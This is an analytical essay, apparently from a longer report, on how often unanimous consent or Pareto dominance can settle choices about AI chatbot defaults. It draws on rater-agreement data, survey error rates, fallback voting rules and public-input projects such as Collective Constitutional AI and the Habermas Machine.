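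Zhang, Wang and colleagues read the answers that raters had disagreed about and concluded that most disagreements reflected personal taste or unclear requests rather than mistakes. This is plausible when raters compare a short answer with a long one, but it does not prove that a particular rater disagreed for that reason or would give the same verdict again.

Raters' traits do little to predict their scores. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online tended to see more harm, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to see less. But rater traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or about 7% when the model included combinations of traits, while the features of the request explained 27%. A panel with a few people from every demographic group could therefore easily miss the person who objects.

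### From a few raters to a million people

The 78.1% agreement rate in *PrivacyAlign* can illustrate how to extrapolate. Judging by the paper's other statistics, raters had a third option, presumably a tie, so some mismatches were not opposed preferences. For simplicity, the calculation treats them all as if they were.

In the one-factor normal model, which combines a common taste with private ones, this rate corresponds to a correlation of r = cos(π × 0.219), or about 0.77. But at least two other distributions of support shares fit equally well. In one, 99% of people prefer the same answer on 58.5% of pairs, and people split evenly on the rest. In another, everyone prefers the same answer on 56.2% of pairs, and people again split evenly on the rest.

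The table shows the share of pairs on which a random group would be unanimous.

| Group size | One-factor normal model | 99–1 or even splits | Full agreement or even splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 people | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 people | 43% | 53% | 56% |
| 1,000 people | 8% | 0.003% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 people | 0.9% | practically 0 | 56% |

The three estimates are close enough to be useful for ten people, but for a million they range from almost never to more than half the time. This is true even though the last two distributions differ only in whether 1% of people or nobody opposes the most popular answers.

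Even if everyone in a fairly large sample agrees, a much larger group may not. If 104 randomly chosen people, the number DICES kept, all prefer the same answer in a pair, the chance that a million people would also agree is about 5% under the normal model, almost zero under the second distribution and nearly 100% under the third. The sample does not show which of the three applies.

Without assuming any distribution, we can estimate the most dissent a unanimous sample is likely to have missed. If 2.8% of a population dissented, 104 random raters would all agree about 5% of the time. Their unanimity is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with 28,000 dissenters in a million people. For 300 raters, the figure is still about 10,000.

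Real samples are even more likely than random ones to miss dissenters, because researchers clean their data. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, which is a sensible way to catch careless work but would also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to restore. Such cleaning makes little difference to an average score, but it can remove the dissenters who would have broken unanimity.

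### Data that would narrow the range

More pairs with three raters each would not help, because the agreement rate alone determines how often three people are unanimous. ConvAbuse provides a rough check of this. If there are only two labels, its agreement rate of 84.4% implies 76.6% unanimity among three raters, close to the 78.4% observed with slightly more than three on average. This match does not show how larger groups would behave.

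Many judgements of the same pair are more informative. If 1,000 people rate a pair, researchers can draw random groups of 10, 100 or more from them and see how quickly unanimity disappears as the groups grow. The normal model and the 99–1 distribution predict similar rates of unanimity for 104 people (18% and 21% of pairs), but easily distinguishable rates for 1,000 people (8% and 0.003%).

The raters should be able to report a tie, and should rank all the answers rather than choose a favourite. Some should also repeat the task later with the questions reworded, so that researchers can check whether dissenters really hold the views they reported. The study needs to include ordinary and controversial requests in realistic proportions, and the answers need to vary enough to reveal differences in what people want.

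Even this would not be enough to detect the rarest dissent. Suppose that one person in 100,000 dissented on the pairs with full agreement in the third distribution. A thousand raters would be unanimous on about 56% of all pairs, but a million people would be unanimous on only 0.003%. If exactly one person in a million dissented, a researcher would have to question 950,000 of them to be 95% sure of finding that person.

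It is much easier to show that a pair is incomparable than that one option dominates the other. Two people with opposite preferences are enough, provided both understood the question and give the same answers when asked again.

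## How many people a change affects and what one dissent does

The estimates for a million people assumed that everyone prefers one of the two options. But most people don't care about most changes to a product or a law, and someone who is indifferent cannot block dominance. Only affected people, those who prefer one option to the other, can block it.

A change to a product with a billion users may affect only a handful of them, which makes dominance much more likely. That advantage disappears if people care what the product does for others, or if a few people object by mistake or as a bargaining tactic.

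### Counting only the people who care

Suppose each of n people is indifferent between a and b with probability t, and is otherwise equally likely to prefer either. A given person prefers b with probability (1 − t)/2, and so has no objection to a with probability (1 + t)/2. The chance that nobody objects to a is ((1 + t)/2)<sup>n</sup>. This includes the case where everyone is indifferent, which has probability t<sup>n</sup> and is a tie. Subtracting it gives the chance that a dominates b. Since b is equally likely to dominate a,

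comparable share = 2[((1 + t)/2)<sup>n</sup> − t<sup>n</sup>]

When t = 0, this equals 2<sup>1−n</sup>. If three people are each indifferent half the time, 59% of pairs are comparable, up from 25% when all three always have a preference.

Let k be the average number of affected people, n(1 − t). In a large population, ((1 + t)/2)<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−k/2</sup> and t<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−k</sup>, so the comparable share is about 2(e<sup>−k/2</sup> − e<sup>−k</sup>), which depends only on k and not separately on the size of the population.

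| People affected on average (k) | One option dominates | Everyone is indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.7% | 84% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.005% | 98.7% |
| 20 | 0.009% | 0.0000002% | 99.99% |

The comparable share peaks at 50%, when k is about 1.4. As k falls further, ties become more common, and below about 0.7 most pairs are ties. Ties cause no conflict because nobody minds which option the group picks.

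These figures are higher than they would be if exactly k people were affected each time. With exactly ten people affected, only 0.2% of pairs are comparable. When ten is the average, most of the comparable pairs come from cases where few people are affected.

The people a change affects often favor the same option. If each of the k people affected independently prefers option a with probability p, the chance that nobody objects to a is about e<sup>−k(1−p)</sup>, where k(1 − p) is the expected number of objectors. That chance is above one half only if the expected number of objectors is below about 0.7.

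### Three changes to a product with a billion users

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users for its chatbot ChatGPT in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers that counted accounts and, for visitors who had not logged in, browser cookies, so someone with two accounts would count twice.

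Even a rarely used feature of such a product has many users. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model that only 0.1% of users still chose each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. With 1.2 billion users, 0.1% would be 1.2 million people.

Suppose a fault in this feature troubles one in 10,000 of its 1.2 million users, or 120 people. People rarely want to keep a fault. If one in 1,000 has come to rely on it, the expected number of objectors among the 120 is 0.12, and the chance that nobody objects is 89%. If each person were as likely to object as not, the group would almost never be unanimous. A repair that changes how the feature works for all 1.2 million users would have about 1,200 objectors at the one-in-1,000 rate.

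A new default tone affects far more people. If only 1% of users notice it and care, that is 12 million people. For an even chance that none of them objects, no more than about one in 17 million such people could prefer the old tone.

An optional setting that is off by default changes nothing for people who leave it off, and those who turn it on presumably prefer it. If nobody minds what others choose, adding the setting is a Pareto improvement even if 100 million people use it.

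| Change | People affected | Expected objectors | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for a few users of a rare feature | 120 | 0.12 | 89% |
| Repair that alters the feature for all its users | 1.2 million | 1,200 | practically 0 |
| New default tone | 12 million | 12,000 | practically 0 |
| Optional setting, off by default | those who turn it on | 0 | 100% |

The first three rows assume that one in 1,000 affected people objects. The last row assumes that users care only about their own version and that the setting makes no other user worse off.

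### Personal settings

Choosing a single tone for everyone is one decision that affects millions of people. Letting each user choose a tone replaces it with millions of separate decisions that each affect one person and, like the swaps of private objects, leave everyone else indifferent.

Pareto dominance can still settle a choice among many people with completely independent tastes if each person can have a different option. Suppose a billion people each have a favourite among ten tones. They almost certainly don't all share one, so no single tone dominates the other nine. But giving each person their favourite dominates every arrangement that gives everyone the same tone.

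In its announcement about GPT-4o, OpenAI said users could now select a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Such settings satisfy only people whose preferred version is among the options, and some users still objected to losing the old model. Fortune reported complaints from users who felt less understood by the newer GPT-5.2, partly because of added guardrails that discourage the kind of relationship people had formed with GPT-4o. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid".

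Many people also never change a setting. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These models work through a problem before answering. Willison took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had used the menu for choosing a model. If so, the default still determines what most users get, and changing it affects them.

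Adding a setting may harm nobody, but removing it later harms everyone who has come to depend on it. Keeping every old version takes money and staff time, and OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o partly to focus on its most-used models. If retiring an old model would give other users a better product, they are no longer indifferent to whether it stays, and the number of affected people rises again.

### Why people care what an AI says to others

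What an AI says to one person can affect others, so the case for personal settings is often wrong to assume that each person cares only about their own version. Parents care what a chatbot tells their children. People may also worry that it will flatter a friend who is making a bad decision, help a swindler write to their grandmother, or mislead other voters.

Companies already restrict settings partly for such reasons. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* reports that OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction, and that Altman planned to allow erotica only for verified adults who ask for it. These limits are only indirect evidence of what the public wants, since a company may also adopt them to avoid lawsuits.

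The studies of agreement about AI answers provide more direct evidence. CoVal's participants described how a model should answer questions they might never ask themselves, and the DICES raters judged other people's conversations. Participants in such studies readily form opinions about what an AI should say to someone else, though perhaps only because a researcher asked.

Pareto dominance ignores how strongly people feel, so one person's weak preference against a change is enough to prevent it from dominating. If one person in 100 million would rather that others did not have a certain setting, 1.2 billion users would include about 12 objectors. The chance of having none would be 0.0006%.

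When people have preferences about each other's choices, letting each person control their own choices can also be inefficient. Amartya Sen identified this problem, called the liberal paradox, and Dougherty and Edward studied how often it occurs. Sen's 1970 example was about who should read a novel. In an adapted version, Ana and Ben share a subscription that lets one of them turn on a flirtatious companion mode.

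| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | neither has it | only Ana has it | only Ben has it |
| Ben | only Ana has it | only Ben has it | neither has it |

Ana dislikes the mode but would rather have it herself than let Ben have it. Ben enjoys it but thinks Ana needs it more. If each controls their own account, Ana leaves the mode off and Ben turns it on. Yet both would prefer that only Ana had it, so their free choices lead to a dominated option.

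One response is that Ana's wishes about Ben's account should not count. Excluding such wishes removes the paradox and the 12 objections, but the group then considers only what people prefer for themselves, rather than all their preferences.

### How mistakes break a unanimous vote

A group must judge dominance from the preferences people report, which may differ from their actual preferences. Suppose nobody objects to a change, but each of the n people consulted independently has probability e of wrongly recording an objection. The group then records unanimous consent with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

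| Error rate (e) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| One in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

For a 95% chance of recording true unanimity among a million people, the error rate would have to be about one in 20 million.

Mistaken objections also undo much of the benefit of people being indifferent to a change. A change may affect only two people, but if a company consults all its users, any of the others can object by mistake. Consulting only the affected people would reduce the number of possible errors, but the company would first have to identify them and could miss someone who really objects.

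Survey researchers have measured how often people give careless or false answers. Mercer surveyed 11,114 American adults who had signed up to take online polls for *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026). Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 8% to have served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were built, and 6% to use a social media platform Mercer had invented. Overall, 18% made at least one of these claims. Almost nobody could truthfully answer yes, so the rate for each question is close to a direct measurement of e.

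Estimates of careless or mischievous responding vary with the sample. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless. If careless people choose at random between two options, half of them dissent, so e would be about 2.5% to 7.5%. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, 15% of 6,832 online workers claimed to have at least one of two made-up illnesses. But *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* classed only 2.5% of a Dutch panel as mischievous, compared with 21–22% in earlier work on conspiracy beliefs.

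Bogus answers are probably rarer when people aren't rewarded for finishing quickly. Mercer describes them as mainly a problem in polls that people join to collect rewards. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of respondents in such polls said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare characteristics, compared with 1–2% in panels recruited by random sampling. Users who bother to object to a software change may be more careful still. But even an error rate of 0.001% would produce about ten false objections among a million people.

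When real dissent is rare, most recorded dissent may be false. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of American adolescents in which 253 said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who met them in person could confirm only two. Litman and colleagues also repeated a government survey in which 4% of Americans had reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Everyone in their own samples who reported swallowing household cleaners had failed checks for attention or honesty.

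The wording of a vote affects which kind of error is more common. Litman and colleagues note that problematic respondents tend to answer yes. The question "Do you object?" would therefore produce more false objections than "Do you accept?", which would hide more real ones.

Asking people to confirm their objections helps if their errors are independent. With an error rate of e = 5%, a group of 1,000 people who all agree would almost never be recorded as unanimous. If an objection counts only after the person confirms it, the effective error rate falls to 0.25% and the chance of recording unanimity rises to 8%. A second confirmation raises that chance to 88%. A million people would still produce about 125 false objections after both confirmations, and someone who answers falsely for fun can do so all three times. A near-unanimity threshold would tolerate these errors, but it would also overrule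 sincere objectors.

### Strategic vetoes

Some people object to a change that would benefit them because they hope for a payment or a concession. Buchanan and Tullock worried about such hold-outs. Careful checking can reduce mistakes, but it may not discourage people from objecting strategically.

Holding out makes sense only if it might lead to a better offer. If the vote is final and the only options are the change and the status quo, nobody who prefers the change can gain by voting against it. Suppose the change is worth 1 to someone, and refusing might bring a further 9. Even if a failed attempt means losing the change, that person gains on average by refusing when the chance of success is above one in ten. In a large group the others stand to lose a great deal, so they may well be willing to pay.

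OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. Nothing suggests that they were insincere, but the reversal gave users a reason to expect that complaints would work. Under a strict unanimity rule, a rival company could block every improvement with a single account.

Making each vote final removes the incentive to hold out, provided people believe that no better offer will follow. But the group can then no longer amend a proposal after a sincere objection. For example, if a repair would break a tool that one blind user relies on, the best response might be a slightly different repair, which a final vote rules out.

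### Screening out false objections

A group could instead try to separate genuine objections from mistakes and tactics. Mercer's survey shows how hard this is. It compared three ways of screening respondents:

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Remaining people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Remaining problematic written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions, such as the one about the space station | 18% | 1% | 7% |
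| Automated checks before the survey | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% | about 12% |

Trap questions and automated checks improved the data, but not nearly enough for a unanimous vote among thousands of people. Asking people to be careful may not help. Gallup tested two statements asking respondents to commit to paying attention, and neither significantly reduced careless answers.

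The group could ignore objectors who cannot show that the change would hurt them. This would stop many holdouts, since a person who benefits from a repair will struggle to document a loss. It would also exclude people who can't or won't provide proof. When Mercer asked for names and addresses, only 49% agreed, and those who refused seemed more honest. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. If a system with the same requirements had screened out 64% of people, it would probably have excluded a lone sincere objector. Some losses also leave no evidence. A user who finds a new tone cold can't prove it, but dominance is supposed to count that preference.

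A rule that ignores people's wishes about other people's settings would make dominance far more common and stop people from blocking a change out of spite. But the group would then be deciding whose preferences matter, as Calabresi objected. For example, few people would ignore a parent's wishes about a child's chatbot, but many would ignore a stranger's distaste for another adult's.

Requiring objectors to give a written reason takes effort, which discourages careless objections, and it may reveal a problem that the group can fix. It also favours people who write easily. When Mercer asked respondents what they would like politicians to know about their situation, 69% gave a relevant answer, 19% gave none and 12% gave an unusable one. The question was optional, and people with a serious objection would probably try harder, but some would still fail to give a usable reason. The requirement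 also does little to stop deliberate holdouts, who can make up a reason or have an AI write one. Mercer classed 1% of the answers as probably written by AI and cautioned that subtler ones may have escaped notice. If the group appoints someone to reject bad reasons, members lose their individual vetoes, because an objection counts only when that person accepts it.

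## What a consensus rule does when no option has everyone's consent

Many proposals would meet sincere objections even if a group could screen out every false one. Pareto dominance doesn't specify what happens then. The existing option can stay in force, whoever controls the decision can choose among the undominated options, or the group can apply a second rule such as a majority vote. When few pairs of options are comparable, the choice among these fallbacks determines most outcomes. People who argue about unanimity may therefore disagree only because they assume different fallbacks.

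### One default under three fallbacks

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and its developer is choosing how it should reply by default when someone asks whether to leave a secure job and start a business. There are five candidates:

- a: set out the arguments on both sides (the present default)
- b: give a frank recommendation
- c: encourage the user
- d: ask about savings and family before answering
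- e: do the same as a, but add a long disclaimer

| Users | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | a | e | d | b | c |
| 45 | b | d | a | e | c |
| 35 | c | d | a | e | b |

All 100 users rank a above e, so a dominates e. The other nine pairs are incomparable, which leaves a, b, c and d undominated.

If a change needs everyone's consent, option a stays. Only 20 users rank it first and 80 would rather have d, but those 20 can block every change because the developer released a first. If the developer had released b, c or d first, that option would stay. If it had released e first, the group would have moved to a and stopped there.

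If the developer may choose any undominated option, the users' rankings rule out only e. One more user who likes disclaimers, and so ranks e above a, would make e eligible too. In the independent-preferences model, 20 people who rank 1,000 options leave at least 999 of them undominated on average, so the developer, which probably also wrote the list, can choose almost anything on it. It can truthfully claim that no alternative dominates its choice, but the same is true of almost every option.

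A second rule takes the choice away from the developer, but different rules pick different winners:

| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| The present default stays | a |
| The developer chooses | a, b, c or d |
| Most first choices | b |
| Majority vote on each pair | d |
| Borda count | d |
| A change needs 80% support | d |
| A change needs 90% support | a |

The last row shows that a near-unanimity rule also needs a fallback. No option has 90% support against a, so the present default stays in place, as it does under unanimity.

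### The case for each fallback

Keeping the status quo protects people whom a change would hurt badly. Suppose a new default makes replies slightly quicker for a million users but drops a helpline number that 50 of them need in a crisis. The change would pass under a 99% rule. With a veto, any one of the 50 could stop it without proving how much they would lose, if they noticed it in time.

But a veto protects people only from changes to the default. If the current default leaves out the helpline number, a single user who finds such messages annoying can block adding it. A group could instead agree in advance to fall back on the most cautious option, or reserve the veto for grave harms. Somebody would then have to judge which option is most cautious, or which harms are grave.

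The argument for developer discretion is that somebody has to choose, and the developer knows things that users do not. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI handled public suggestions for its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Reviewers also considered whether looser rules might enable mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended. People who judge one reply at a time have little reason to think about either question.

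These are good reasons to give developers some say, but they do not show that a developer will weigh its users' interests fairly against its own. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets limits on how other companies and users can direct its models. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI, warns that private defaults become global rules when there are no alternatives.

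A second rule lets people know in advance how the group will settle conflicts. But someone has to choose that rule, and in the example the choice of rule decides between b and d. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bootstrapping problem, in which whoever designs a participatory process makes value judgements before anyone can authorize them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

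Several projects have tried to find public agreement about what AI systems should do, or to use AI to help people reach agreement. None of the main ones required unanimity, so each needed a way to handle disagreement.

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers admitted only people who had already read about or discussed generative AI.

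Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted.

The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which would have just missed the cut-off of 0.723. They set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95, to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.

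The number of groups determines whether this score works like an ordinary vote, a unanimity rule, or something in between. With one group, it is the share of people who agree. If every person formed a separate group and the score used their actual votes, it would be 1 when everyone agreed and 0 otherwise. Multiplying across two groups stops a large group from outvoting a small one that is solidly opposed, but it gives no individual a veto.

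Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree. The median on their measure of polarization was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. That is broad agreement by political standards, but ten people chosen at random would all agree with such a statement only 26% of the time, and 100 people would all agree less than two times in a million.

*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of its own project, gives the example of two conflicting statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution included neither. This left the conflict unsettled, because the model must still respond when the question comes up, and its other training then determines how.

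Participants voted only once, so the researchers did not measure agreement before and after. They compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well at maths and language tasks. Separately hired raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. These results suggest that public input did little damage to the model, but they do not show whether the participants would have preferred it.

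*AI of the People, by the People, for the People (2026)* objects that the procedure offers no formal guarantees. It proposes treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, with values as the candidates. Researchers could then prove, for example, how large a minority must be to guarantee that one of its principles is included.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran it in five steps:

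1. Groups of about five people each wrote a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to choose which drafts to show.
3. The members ranked those drafts, and a ranked-choice vote picked a winner.
4. Each member wrote a private critique of the winner.
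5. The system produced revised statements, and the members voted again.

A statement won by getting more support than its rivals, with no minimum required. The researchers also measured agreement on the underlying questions. In one of three main sets of groups, the share of groups in which all five people took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two sets showed similar shifts. The average gap between the larger and smaller sides grew by about eight percentage points. In a comparison experiment, people who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, which is good evidence that the mediated process made a difference.

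Both shares are well above the 6% expected if preferences were independent. But, as with the rating datasets, agreement in such small groups is weak evidence of agreement in large ones. Tessler and colleagues argue that newer models could handle hundreds of participants, though they tested no group larger than five.

Opinions can also move in the same direction without bringing a population closer to consensus. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. If everyone else was opposed, the chance that two random participants agreed rose from 52% to 62.5%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. On the same assumption, the chance of agreement fell from 52% to 50%, because the assembly moved from a clear majority against to a nearly even split.

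The system handled conflict by revising the statement in response to critiques. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Minorities therefore had more influence on the revised statements than their share of the group, but they could not block a statement.

People can also endorse a statement without agreeing with it. Tessler and colleagues note that some people may have approved of a statement as a fair record of the group's disagreement. In a third of rounds, participants reported that their original opinion still expressed their view better than the final statement. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* criticizes the design for overemphasizing how desirable agreement is.

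The people running such a system can change how much one dissenter counts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes an earlier version that could select statements by adding up everyone's predicted approval, or by looking only at the person who approved least. The second method is closer to a veto, but it assumes that one person's approval is comparable with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate their dislike.

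### OpenAI's public input and later proposals

OpenAI's 2025 project used data from the CoVal study, in which roughly 1,000 participants each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories.

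A researcher and an automated system separately looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. The automated system tested whether each proposed change brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI set no threshold of public support for adopting a change. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, OpenAI declined to adopt two proposals that participants had supported, one on tailored political content and one on erotica for adults.

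OpenAI published no figures for agreement before and after the changes, and it did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. The public could suggest changes through the survey but could not make or block them, so the decisions remained at OpenAI's discretion. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is continuing to invest in this kind of public feedback.

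Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution should record disagreement instead of hiding it. They use Denmark as their example of a country that might write one for a national AI model. A deliberative body would give each provision one of three labels:

- *Settled*, if members converge on a text without material objection.
- *Contested*, if disagreement persists. The constitution then includes a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing.
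- *Underdetermined*, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the laws of different countries conflict.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and comes from a constituency rather than from individuals. Because of the last condition, a person whose objection nobody shares cannot veto a provision or even get it marked as contested, although the same objection could make two options incomparable under Pareto dominance.

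The label also doesn't determine what a model should do. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present the range of views, follow the main text while offering minority versions, or refer the matter to a human. They leave this choice to the people who train and deploy the model.

So far the evidence for this proposal comes from simulations, in which the constitution remained stable even if half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good intent held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. The simulations tested resistance to sabotage but did not test whether real citizens would agree.

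| Source | What counts as consensus | Agreement before and after | What happens to conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A score of at least about 0.723 | Not measured | Both sides' statements left out |
| Tessler and colleagues | Winning a ranked vote | Unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% | Critique, revision and a second vote |
| OpenAI | No fixed threshold | Not published | Internal review |
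| Beltoft and colleagues | No material objection after discussion | Simulations only | Minority texts kept beside the main one |

"Consensus" can also mean much less than any of these. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy (2026)* trains a model to write a "consensus view" with a prompt that makes the view favourable whenever more than half the participants agree, so three out of five are enough.

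### Offering several versions

A developer can avoid some conflicts by offering several options. In the chatbot example, a menu of a, b and c gives all 100 users their favourite. But each version costs money to maintain, and large populations have more than three sets of tastes, so the developer needs a way to choose a few to offer.

Boehmer and Wittmann, who treat objectives as voters, compare three ways to choose a small set that represents all the undominated options. They measure how different two options are by adding up the differences in the options' scores across all voters.

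- *Uniformity* makes the selected options as different from one another as possible.
- *Coverage* keeps the distance from any omitted option to its nearest selected one as small as possible.
- *Directed coverage*, which they introduce, counts only the ways in which an omitted option is better than the selected one.

Boehmer and Wittmann prove that under uniformity or coverage, an option can lose its place in the set when it is improved, because it may become more like another option or easier to cover. Directed coverage does not have this flaw. But all three measures aim to represent the options fairly rather than to satisfy the voters. Boehmer and Wittmann assume that a decision maker will look at the set and pick one option from it.

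Few-for-many optimization aims more directly at satisfying everyone. Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization*, describe the goal as finding a few solutions, perhaps fewer than 10 for more than 100 objectives, so that at least one of them serves each objective well. If f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the cost of solution x on objective i, the usual method chooses the set that minimizes

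sum over all i of [the smallest f<sub>i</sub>(x) among the solutions x in the set]

If each user is an objective, f<sub>i</sub>(x) could be the place of version x in user i's ranking. Using the sum then means assuming that each user picks the version they rank highest on the menu. Another method minimizes the worst result across the objectives instead of the total.

The table applies these methods to the chatbot example when the developer can afford only two versions. Scores are positions in the users' full rankings.

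| Method | Versions selected |
|---|---|
| Uniformity | b and c |
| Coverage | c and d |
| Directed coverage | b and d |
| Few-for-many, best total | b and c |
| Few-for-many, best worst case | a and d |

The pair b and c gives 80 users their favourite but leaves 20 with their fourth choice. The pair a and d gives everyone their first or second choice, but only 20 get their favourite. Choosing a method therefore means deciding how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

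Shang and colleagues explain that a few solutions can serve many objectives because one solution often suits a whole group of them. Their algorithm keeps a small set of solutions, repeatedly adds a new one, and removes the one that contributes least to the set. It outperformed existing methods on their tests. But they built those tests by expanding problems with few objectives into ones with many correlated objectives, so the results do not show how few versions would serve a million people with more varied tastes. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

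A menu that includes a version to suit each user removes conflicts over what each of them receives. Under a unanimity rule, the menu must also include the status quo, or the 20 users who like option a would object. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults that reflect different values. The minority texts in a living constitution could serve the same purpose.

Offering several versions of a chatbot still leaves some conflicts unresolved. Someone has to choose a default for users who never pick a version, and people may care about which versions others use. For example, if one person wants a chatbot to write tailored political messages and another wants no chatbot to write them for anyone, no set of versions can satisfy both.
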